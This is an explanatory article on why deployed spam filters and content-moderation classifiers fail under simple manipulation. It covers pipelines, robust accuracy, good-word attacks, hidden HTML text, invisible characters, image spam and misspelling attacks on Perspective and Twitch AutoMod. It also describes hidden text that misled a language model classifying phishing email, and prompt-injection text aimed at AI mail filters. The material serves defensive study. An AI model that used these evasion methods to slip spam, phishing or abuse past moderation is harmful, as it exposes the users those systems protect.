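# Why deployed content-moderation and spam detectors keep failing under simple manipulation

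## How a detection pipeline works and what robustness means in the laboratory

Content moderation is the work of finding and acting on material that an online service prohibits, such as spam, malware, harassment or illegal images. Large services cannot do it by hand. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), people post billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every day, and for most kinds of violation the company's software finds more than 90% of the items it acts on before any user reports them. That percentage excludes violations that Meta missed. Mail providers face the same problem, and spammers have long tried to evade their filters. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first demonstrations that altered messages could fool a spam filter's classifier were published in 2004.

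A detector is any automated component that labels content as allowed or prohibited. It may be a hand-written rule, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model. Services rarely rely on a single detector and instead run all content through a pipeline, which is a sequence of checks, routing, human review and appeal. Evasion means changing prohibited content so that a detector labels it as allowed but it still serves the sender's purpose.

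### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a fraudster emails a fake invoice, with a malicious PDF attached, to several thousand office workers. When the sending server connects, the receiving service knows little more than that server's address. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* describes a first check that compares the sender with records of past behaviour and rejects most spam. Further checks establish whether the domain in the sender line authorises this server to send its mail. Microsoft's guide to Defender for Office 365 adds checks for whether a known account has begun to behave oddly and whether a stranger's name imitates somebody the recipient usually writes to. None of these checks uses the text of the invoice. Messages that pass go on to the next stage, along with what the service has learned about the sender. According to the same guide, these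 early blocks were once critical but are now fairly easy to get past and stop less traffic than they used to.

The service then checks the attachment against a list of known bad files by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A lookup takes almost no computation and rarely makes a mistake about an exact copy, but a new file matches nothing on the list. The list is valuable because it is shared. When Microsoft's scanners find a malicious attachment, they add its hash, and a hash of its active content, to a reputation store that blocks the file for every customer. Platforms that host pictures and video use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone alters the file slightly.

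If nothing matches, fast classifiers take over. In Microsoft's pipeline, some models check the header, body and links for signs of phishing, while others look at the message's structure and word frequencies. Each model gives the message a score. The attachment may follow a separate path. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, describe how Gmail scans for malware in three steps. It first runs a quick search for known signatures, then a router identifies the file's type, and finally a scanner specialised in that type examines the file. The router, which includes a small neural network called Magika, doesn't check whether a file is malicious, but the specialised scanners depend on it to send them the right files.

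The remaining content goes to checks that are slower and take more computing power. Microsoft opens attachments in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run without doing harm, and observes what they do. Language models increasingly do this slower check for posts and videos. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model's prompt contains a task instruction, the written policy, the content, and account details such as the user's name, bio and stated country. The model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning.

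Pipelines use this order to save computation. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a system in production at TikTok. A lightweight router compares each new video with a bank of "seed" videos already known to be high-risk, and forwards only those that resemble one to a large model that can process both images and text. The router removes 97.5% of the traffic, and the full system needs 1.5% of the computation that running the large model on every video would take. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, reports that platforms more generally reserve large language models for grey-area cases, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, because using them to check every post is too slow and expensive.

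The order also affects security, depending on whether an early check can clear content or only block it. A hash lookup can only block a file. If it finds no match, the file moves on and a later scanner may still catch it. TikTok's router can clear a video without sending it to the large model. If the router forwarded 90% of prohibited videos and the large model caught 90% of those, together they would catch 81%, and no improvement to the large model could raise the total above 90%. Wang and colleagues list missed detections at the router as a limitation, but their offline tests cannot measure how many there are, because they drew their 50,000 test videos from those the router had forwarded.

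*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an automated moderator labels everything and the service escalates ambiguous or low-confidence decisions to human reviewers. Because there are always more items than reviewers, the order of the queue matters. Meta ranks items in its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

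This stage is changing quickly. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta would send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. In November, Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) relayed complaints that Meta employees had made to the *Guardian* about "skeleton teams" and wrongly removed posts, especially in cases that were nuanced or not in English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts may be accurate, since average performance can improve while performance on hard cases gets worse.

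Some mistakes can be corrected after the detector makes its decision. Mail recipients can report good mail marked as bad or bad mail let through, and Microsoft can also remove a message from mailboxes when it learns after delivery that the message was malicious. Platform users can appeal when their posts disappear. Platforms get more complaints about permitted posts they removed than about prohibited posts they missed, because people who get a prohibited post through have no reason to appeal.

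Verdicts then return to the detectors as training labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the traditional loop, in which human annotators label content under written guidelines, and engineers train a model on those labels, deploy it, and refine it with feedback and new data. A newer design, in *Case as Judge* (2026), judges new content by its similarity to a library of past cases, without retraining. Human moderators audit a sample from each batch of logged cases, and the batch enters the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels match their judgment. Such checks help keep wrong labels from spreading, but only for items that someone looks at again. A prohibited item that the pipeline released and nobody reported stays logged as allowed unless an audit happens to sample it.

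### Errors, thresholds and what the sender knows

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is permitted content that the detector flags, and a false negative is prohibited content that it misses. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are prohibited. It flags 90 messages, and 80 of those are prohibited, so it has made 10 false positives and 20 false negatives. Its recall, the share of prohibited items that it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are prohibited, is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

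Those figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector acts. With a higher threshold, the same model might flag only 50 messages, 49 of them correctly, which would raise precision to 98% but lower recall to 49%. A recall figure therefore means little unless the false positives are reported with it. Services often use more than one threshold. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that the company's systems might remove an item when they were nearly certain of a violation and would queue a less certain one for reviewers. Email services tolerate very few false positives. Microsoft's service targets are to stop more than 99% of spam and to keep false positives below one in 250,000. Real traffic also contains far less prohibited material than this example's one message in ten, which makes high precision much harder to maintain.

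An evader tries to move an item from above the threshold to below it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally caught items that the detector passes after the change. The difficulty depends partly on what the evader knows. In a white-box attack, the evader has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes lower the score most. In a black-box attack, the evader has only the model's outputs, or no access at all. Some black-box attacks send many queries and adjust the content based on the results. This is easiest when the service returns a score, as moderation APIs (hosted services that return verdicts or scores to developers) commonly do, but it also works when the service returns only a yes or no. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

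A transfer attack avoids querying the target. The evader builds or obtains a substitute model, finds a change that fools it, and then uses that change on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between their classes. Publishing a model can also turn a black-box target into a white-box one. For example, Google had released Magika as open source, and Nasr and colleagues found that Gmail was running the same model. NIST warns people who test defences that the field has a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones. A serious evaluation therefore needs adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

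### Accuracy under the worst small change

Researchers who study this problem in the laboratory have mostly settled on one measure. Take a test item *x* with correct label *y*, and let someone add any change δ whose size is at most ε. The model *f* gets credit for the item only if it gives the correct label after every such change. Robust accuracy is the share of test items that earn the credit:

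$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Ordinary or "clean" accuracy is the same quantity with ε set to zero.

A toy detector illustrates the formula. Each picture consists of three brightness values between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies them by 2, −1 and 1, adds the results, and flags the picture if the total exceeds 1. A prohibited picture with values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the detector flags it. If each value can change by at most ε = 0.05, the worst change darkens the first and third values and brightens the second, each by the full 0.05. The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.2, to 0.9, and the picture passes. A picture that scored 1.5 would still be flagged, because no permitted change can lower the score by more than 0.2. If the detector labels nine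 out of ten pictures correctly, and four of those nine score within 0.2 of the threshold, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

Real images have many more values. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072, and changes too faint to notice can add up across them to a large shift in the score. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

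No simple calculation gives the most damaging change to a neural network's input, so researchers search for it, usually by following the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. A failed search does not prove that no damaging change exists, so published robustness figures tend to be too high. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. Standardised attacks have since made the figures more reliable.

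The same formula suggests a remedy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of training as

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *L* for its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each training example. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model does well even on that changed version. This is adversarial training: training a model on manipulated examples with their correct labels.

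Robust accuracy, the method's own measure, has risen substantially since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 robust models from a public leaderboard for the same data, with average accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model scores 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively. Permitted changes still flip about one in five of the images it first classifies correctly (the attack success rate). The gain in robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%.

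### What the measure leaves out

Under the laboratory rules, the attacker receives an item drawn at random and may make a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to follow the strictest version of those rules, in which no human could notice the change, and could not find a compelling one. Their counter-example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to get past an automated copyright check, but its viewers know what they are watching and will put up with a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. The sender can make the change as large and obvious as they like, provided the fight remains watchable. Mathematical distance is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a very large δ.

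Nasr and colleagues point out that a file is malicious if it does malicious things, however many of its bytes have changed, so for malware even human perception is not the test. They still count altered bytes to gauge how fragile a model is, but the sender is not limited to any number of changes. Spammers don't have to start from an existing message. Some compose an image from scratch to carry their text past the filter, which leaves no *x* to measure δ from.

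Robust accuracy is also an average over test items, but a sender can choose which item to post. A model that withstands every small change to three quarters of its test images has passed a demanding test, yet a sender who finds one image like those in the remaining quarter can post it repeatedly.

The sender also doesn't have to attack the model that the researchers tested. The fraudster with the invoice can put the text in the body, in a picture or behind a link, and can send it from a hijacked account with a clean record. A sender who attacks the router may not need to attack the scanner. The laboratory score covers only one component, and there is no equivalent score for the ways around it.

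Senders can also try repeatedly. If each new variant of a message had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a sender who tried 50 variants would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The laboratory test leaves out repeated attempts, including the ways they can help the defender. Failed attempts can damage the sender's reputation and give the defender fresh examples, and a single detection can block a file for every customer. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who can respond after seeing the attack has a considerable advantage over one who must anticipate every attack. A pipeline can therefore be safer than its weakest model's score suggests, or much less safe, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. It is also disputed which of these openings real senders use most.

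Simple changes still work against current products. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), a black-box audit of commercial image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, reports that simple image transformations are enough to break them. These transformations are old and well known, and the companies that run the detectors have the data, money and research staff to test against them. Why, then, do detectors that score well on tests still fail so easily?

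## Spam filters and the effect of added or hidden words

Detectors fail under simple manipulation largely because of how they combine evidence. The statistical spam filter is the clearest example, because its whole decision is a sum, and a sender who can add terms can change the result. Spammers worked this out in the early 2000s, and in 2026 they were still using versions of the trick in campaigns of more than a million messages.

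### How a filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter learns from mail that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate, by counting how often each word appears in each kind. When a new message arrives, the filter looks up its words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and adds up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{legit}\mid\text{message})}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

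The first term on the right is the overall balance of spam and legitimate mail, and each further term is one word's contribution. A word twice as common in spam adds log 2, or about 0.69, and a word twice as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The total, called the log-odds, is zero when the message has an even chance of being spam and +5.0 when the chance is about 99%. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence. This assumption is false of real language, but it means the calculation takes very little computation.

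Suppose a fraudulent loan offer has log-odds of +5.0 of being spam. The sender adds ten ordinary words, each half as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail. Together they contribute 10 × (−0.69) = −6.9, so the total falls to about −1.9, or a 13% chance of spam. The offer is unchanged, and a reader would skip over the extra words. The filter gives them full weight because it cannot distinguish them from the words that carry the message.

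The sender may not need all ten words, because mail services set high thresholds to avoid false positives. If this filter acts only above a 99% spam probability (log-odds of about 4.6), a single ordinary word lowers the score to 4.3 and the message passes.

Paul Graham, the programmer whose essays made these filters popular, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) that spammers have only two options, which are to add more good tokens (words or other units that the filter counts) or use fewer bad ones. His own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam at the time, and he thought the tricks were failing.

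### Finding the good words

Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts Graham's reason for this confidence. To outweigh incriminating words, a spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from their work. These words differ from person to person, and the spammer doesn't know them.

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, tested whether added words could get spam past a filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then simulated a spammer who could learn which messages arrived. He sent 10,000 copies to a single user, each with different random words and a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This produced a small set of words that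 could get a spam message past the first filter. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, partly because a mail program that blocks remote images prevents the spammer from learning which messages arrived.

In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) what the best possible spammer would do and how a filter should respond. They treated the problem as a game in which both sides have costs. In the simplest version, each added word costs the spammer one unit and each delivered spam earns 20, so the spammer can justify adding up to 20 words. The spammer starts with the words that lower the score most and stops once the message passes. They tested this attack on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after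 it.

Their improved filter works backwards from the attack. If *A*(*x*) is the message that the spammer sends in place of an original spam *x*, then the probability of seeing a particular message *x*′ as spam is the sum over all the originals that would have turned into it:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

This filter treats a message as suspicious if it would look like spam without the few words that most make it look legitimate. Under attack, it missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the ordinary filter missed without an attack, and it flagged no legitimate mail.

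That success depends on the spammer following the predicted strategy exactly, with full knowledge of the original filter and no idea that it has changed. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. Spammers overused the good words until those words became evidence of spam, then dropped them, which made the words signs of legitimate mail again.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn about a filter by experiment. Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. It compared naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. The study used 500,000 training messages labelled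 by Hotmail users and 10,000 test messages from the first week of May 2004.

Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become slight evidence of spam. Common English words did help spam get through, but it took more than 800 of them. Words that were frequent in ordinary text and rare in a public archive of spam worked best. With the right source of ordinary text, 112 of these words were enough to get past a naive Bayes filter and 149 to get past a maximum entropy filter, and the spammer didn't need to send any test messages. Graham's objection had less force here because Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody, so a word that helped spam reach one recipient would help it reach all of them. They used a single filter because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages to train a personal one.

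A spammer who can send test messages through the filter needs to add far fewer words than one who can't. In Lowd and Meek's method, the spammer finds a message that the filter only just classifies as spam, then adds words to see which ones make the filter accept it. The spammer can use the first words that work or keep testing to find the best ones.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
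|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Sending sixty thousand test messages would be reasonable for someone who plans to send ten million, but not for someone attacking a filter that protects a thousand accounts.

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate, but it was much easier to defeat by sending it test messages because it placed large weights on a few telling words. Its strongest good word alone supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Limiting the weights made the attacks harder, but Lowd and Meek expected tighter limits to reduce accuracy on normal mail. They also allowed a 10% false positive rate, far higher than a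 mail service would accept, although users' labelling errors accounted for some of it. The filters were more vulnerable at 5%, as the threshold example above would suggest, so the higher rate did not exaggerate the weakness.

Frequent retraining was the only defence found effective in the study. Without it, the attacks that used test messages reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages that included spam altered by these attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But the retest used the same word lists as the retraining, so it shows only that filters can learn to resist a known list. A spammer could start again with a new one. Retraining also lets spammers try to corrupt the training data through false user reports.

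### Text that the recipient never sees

A hundred stray words in a sales pitch look odd, so spammers began to hide them. In a January post to a security mailing list, FitzGerald (2004) described spam padded with normal text from other sources in a very small font. Most commercial email is written in HTML, the language of web pages, and its source can contain text that the mail program doesn't display, or displays in the background colour or at a size too small to see. A filter that reads the source counts this hidden text along with the rest of the message.

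Spammers can use hidden text for both of Graham's options. They can add good tokens by hiding whole paragraphs of harmless prose in a message, or remove a bad token by inserting invisible characters into a suspicious word. The recipient still sees the word intact, but the filter processes it as fragments that it has not learned to associate with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) noted that spammers focused particularly on manipulating HTML to hide words such as "Viagra" from filters. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes a more recent phishing message whose sender broke up words in both the subject and the body with invisible hyphens.

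Filters can respond by removing invisible characters before they analyse the words, or by using a text encoder that tolerates broken words, such as Google's RETVec. They can also treat hidden content itself as evidence of spam. *Too salty to handle*, a study by Cisco's security research group, Talos, that covers March 2024 to July 2025, found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. However, a filter can't block every message with hidden content, because legitimate newsletters often contain several layouts and display only the one that fits the reader's screen, and many carry invisible tracking images.

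Senders also use hidden text for purposes other than changing the word score. In January 2025 Cisco Talos described an English phishing email, supposedly from the retailer Harbor Freight, that contained hidden French words. Microsoft's filtering service labelled the email as French. A wrong language label matters if later checks depend on it, much as Gmail's malware scanners depend on the file type assigned by the router.

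Language models have the same weakness if they receive the source of the email. The later Talos study gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, the full HTML of a phishing message about an expiring password. The model correctly identified the message as a request for action. After the researchers added a short hidden passage, it identified the message as being about scheduling a meeting. This test on one email doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that better language understanding helps little when the text a model receives differs from what the recipient sees.

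### Text moved into pictures

Around 2004, spammers also began putting the entire message into an image, which most mail programs displayed as soon as the recipient opened the email. Word-based filters then had no suspicious words to count, and many of these emails also included innocent text to lower their spam score further. By the end of 2006, image spam made up more than half of all spam.

Filter developers added optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, and passed the result to the usual word analysis. They also stored fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then distorted the lettering, much like the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that OCR misread it and the fingerprints no longer matched. Developers responded with detectors that used visual features instead of the words, such as the number of colours, the area covered by text,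 and signs of distortion.

Image spam declined from mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008, though it revived briefly in late 2011. It is hard to say how much the detectors contributed to the decline. Images also take more bandwidth than text, so a spammer who switched to images could send fewer messages in the same time.

According to Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026), the company's filter can now also use OCR to read text from a picture of the message as it would appear on screen. This leaves out hidden paragraphs and rejoins split words. It takes more computation than reading the source, but it gives the filter roughly the same text the recipient sees.

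### Old test collections and working mail services

Neural networks, which take account of word order and context, have replaced naive Bayes in much of the research, but they are still vulnerable to added text. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural filters on three public mail collections, the newest from 2007. On the collection that contains mail from employees of the energy company Enron, the filters were 97% to 99% accurate before any manipulation. For five of them, adding a legitimate sentence to each spam message raised the share of spam that passed from 1–5% to 3–18%. (The published figures for the sixth appear to have two rows swapped.) When random letters were inserted into the words most typical of spam, 28% to 74% of spam passed. Such letters would put off many recipients unless they were hidden.

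Synonyms had little effect in that comparison. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) instead searched for the most damaging substitutions on the 2007 collection. They replaced about 10% of the words while keeping the meaning and style close to the original. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 15.1% for naive Bayes and from 99.1% to 39.8% for a recurrent neural network. Random substitutions barely changed either model's accuracy, so the damage came from the choice of substitutions rather than the number of words replaced.

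Their explanation applies to both old and new filters. A language has so many words that, in any limited training set, some will by chance appear mostly in spam or mostly in legitimate mail. The filter learns these coincidences along with the real patterns. These coincidences cause few errors on ordinary test mail, but an attacker can look for them and use them all at once.

None of these experiments tested a complete mail service. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed even the links and numbers from their messages before classifying them. People have complained about the omission of sender data for two decades. Graham-Cumming described a 2004 experiment in which adding 50 common words got spam past the SpamBayes filter. He also described the objection that the test emails had minimal headers, the technical records of a message's origin that most such filters use heavily.

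Sender data protects better against added words when the service checks it separately, before reading the text, than when the filter adds it to the word score. Suppose the loan offer with ten added words, which now scores −1.9, comes from a server that is 55 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Adding this evidence to the sum raises the score by 4.0 to +2.1, or an 89% probability of spam, but the sender can cancel the increase with six more ordinary words. If the service instead rejects the server's mail before reading the text, no number of added words will help, and the sender needs a server with a better reputation.

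Recent campaigns suggest that spammers know invisible characters can help their mail evade filters. On 9 February 2026, Microsoft saw the number of emails containing a rare set of these characters jump from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The characters split words such as "funding" in fake business-loan offers. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day, and heavy use of the characters lasted about three months. The spammers sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, an established marketing platform, so the messages had valid authentication and benefited from the platform's good reputation.

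Even so, Microsoft reports that more than 99% of the messages were flagged by checks that didn't depend on spotting the characters, including sender and link reputation, text classifiers and tests for impersonated brands. The company doesn't say how many of the rest reached an inbox, but 1% of the peak day's traffic would be almost 24,000 messages. The characters also made the mail easier to identify, since almost no legitimate email contains them. Microsoft had to correct its first rule for finding them because it also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

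It is unclear how much the invisible characters helped the spammers. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation system classifies messages the same way with or without them. If that was already true in February, something else got the campaign past the platform's checks. The campaign also began before the spammers adopted the characters and continued after they dropped them.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes a closer descendant of the good-word attack. Since April the company had detected more than a million phishing emails offering gift cards and reward points. The emails contained hidden stories and notes with words such as "puppy" and "rhythm" to offset "rewards" and "expires". They came from hijacked websites or lookalike domains and passed DKIM, which uses a digital signature to confirm which domain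 authorised a message but can't establish that the domain's owner is honest.

Other senders have targeted language models. The mail-security company Sublime Security found phishing emails that contained hidden text, including an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. "We did not see it work," its threat researcher Luke Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, though he could imagine cases where it would. CyberMaterial's *Scammers bypass AI email filters* covers the same research under a more alarming headline, but puts such attacks at less than 1% of observed mail.

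These reports come from companies that sell mail filters. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that firms selling statistical filters said added words didn't work, while firms selling other kinds said the words did work. The counts are good evidence that senders use hidden text on a large scale, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds, because a company can count only the messages it eventually detected.

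## Altered spelling and layout in text moderation

People who post abuse can use the spammers' tricks of adding harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones. They don't need to hide the changes, because readers can easily understand a misspelled insult. Comments and chat messages are also shorter than emails, so the detector often has only a sentence or two to judge, and altering one word can remove most of the evidence.

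### From characters to a score

A text detector turns a string of characters into a score in four steps. Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't matter, for example by changing capitals to lower case or deleting punctuation. A tokeniser then cuts the string into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, so that tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. Finally, it combines the vectors and converts the result into a score.

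Suppose "muddlewit" has become a popular insult and appears often in the training data. The table shows what three kinds of model might receive as input after a sender alters the word. The subword splits are illustrative, because each tokeniser has its own list of pieces.

| Text as typed | Whole-word tokens | Subword tokens | Three-character sequences that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| muddlewit | muddlewit | muddle, wit | 7 of 7 |
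| mudd.lewit | unknown | mud, d, ., lew, it | 5 of 7 |
| muddl ewit | unknown, unknown | mud, dl, ew, it | 5 of 7 |
| muddelwit | unknown | mud, del, wit | 3 of 7 |

A whole-word model has vectors only for the words in its vocabulary and gives every other word the same "unknown" token, so it can't distinguish an altered insult from a rare surname. A subword model can always split the altered word into known pieces, but it learned the vectors for those pieces from other words. Large language models can often work out the meaning anyway, because their training text contained many misspellings and they use the surrounding words. A character-based model compares short overlapping sequences of characters, most of which stay the same after a small change.

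Normalisation can repair some of the damage before the tokeniser runs. Deleting full stops makes "mudd.lewit" one word again, but replacing them with spaces leaves it split. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a procedure that converts decorative forms such as circled letters into plain ones. Swapped letters need a spelling checker, which will sometimes change a harmless unusual word into an insult. Encoders such as RETVec avoid explicit correction by giving a misspelled word a vector close to the original's.

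A toy model shows how these changes affect the score. Give each token a single number *v* instead of a whole vector, 20 for "muddlewit" and 0 for everything else, and let the model average them over the *n* tokens in the text:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i-2$$

"You are a complete muddlewit" has five tokens with an average value of 4, so *z* is 2 and the score is 0.88. If a misspelling turns the last word into an unknown token with a value of 0, *z* falls to −2 and the score to 0.12. Adding 95 neutral words to the original message has almost the same effect, lowering the average to 0.2 and the score to 0.14. Neutral words are enough here because the token values are averaged, whereas the spam filter added them up, so extra words helped the sender only if they were typical of legitimate mail. Real networks combine tokens in more complicated ways,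 but dilution affects them too, as the largest recent test of layout shows.

### The first tests of Perspective

Perspective is a free moderation API that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores comments for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. That February, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested nine sample phrases from Perspective's website that scored between 79% and 91%. The researchers put dots or spaces inside the rude words, doubled a letter or swapped two, and the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Swapping two letters of "stupid" took "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. Adding "not" to the original phrase lowered its score only to 83%, so the model was responding much more to the rude word than to the meaning of the sentence.

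A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) entered the same altered phrases for their paper *All You Need is "Love"* and got scores of 38% to 94%. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. But when the researchers instead deleted all the spaces and added the word "love", every phrase scored 37% or less, which Perspective classed as unlikely to be toxic.

They also rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research and measured each one's F1 on hateful text, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Deleting spaces reduced the scores of the five word-based detectors from 0.43–0.76 to 0.01 or less, because each comment became a single unknown token. The scores of the two character-based detectors fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55. Adversarial training recovered much of the performance lost to typos, but it didn't help word-based detectors when spaces were missing,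 because the same run-together comment will almost never appear again.

Both kinds of detector performed worse when harmless words were added. Gröndahl and colleagues traced this to an asymmetry in the task. Adding hateful words to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, and adding more ordinary words doesn't undo that. A classifier that weighs ordinary words against hateful ones doesn't account for this asymmetry.

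Jigsaw updated Perspective again in 2022, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service's last day will be 31 December 2026, offers no help with migration, and explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Perspective will be unavailable after this month, so nobody will be able to repeat the evasion measurements made on it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Evasion rates from 2017, 2018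 and 2026 were therefore measured on different models.

### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited the AutoMod moderation tool on Twitch itself, which is closer to real use than testing a single model through an API. Twitch is a live-streaming service where viewers comment in a fast-moving chat. AutoMod uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages for the streamer or a moderator to check, and each streamer can set how strictly it filters different kinds of content.

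The auditors created channels that only they could see. One automated account posted comments, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod had stopped and why. The auditors drew more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets and, counting repeated runs, sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. They set the filters for discrimination and slurs to the maximum, except when testing the settings.

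| Source of the comments | Hateful comments blocked | Comments labelled harmless but blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real social media posts (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
| Comments people wrote to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| Machine-written, mostly implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Real tweets with implicit hate (Implicit Hate Corpus) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful comments. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, which is no better than blocking at random. Stricter settings barely helped. On the tweets with implicit hate, recall rose from 5.3% at the most lenient active setting to 6.4% at the strictest.

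The labels account for some of the apparent errors. The auditors counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, so some of the "harmless" posts that AutoMod blocked had offended at least one annotator. Researchers who label a dataset may also use a different threshold for hateful content than Twitch does. But seven language models did better than AutoMod on a sample of 10,000 comments when the auditors gave them Twitch's guidelines. Twitch may have had practical reasons for using a simpler system, because live chat messages have to be checked very quickly.

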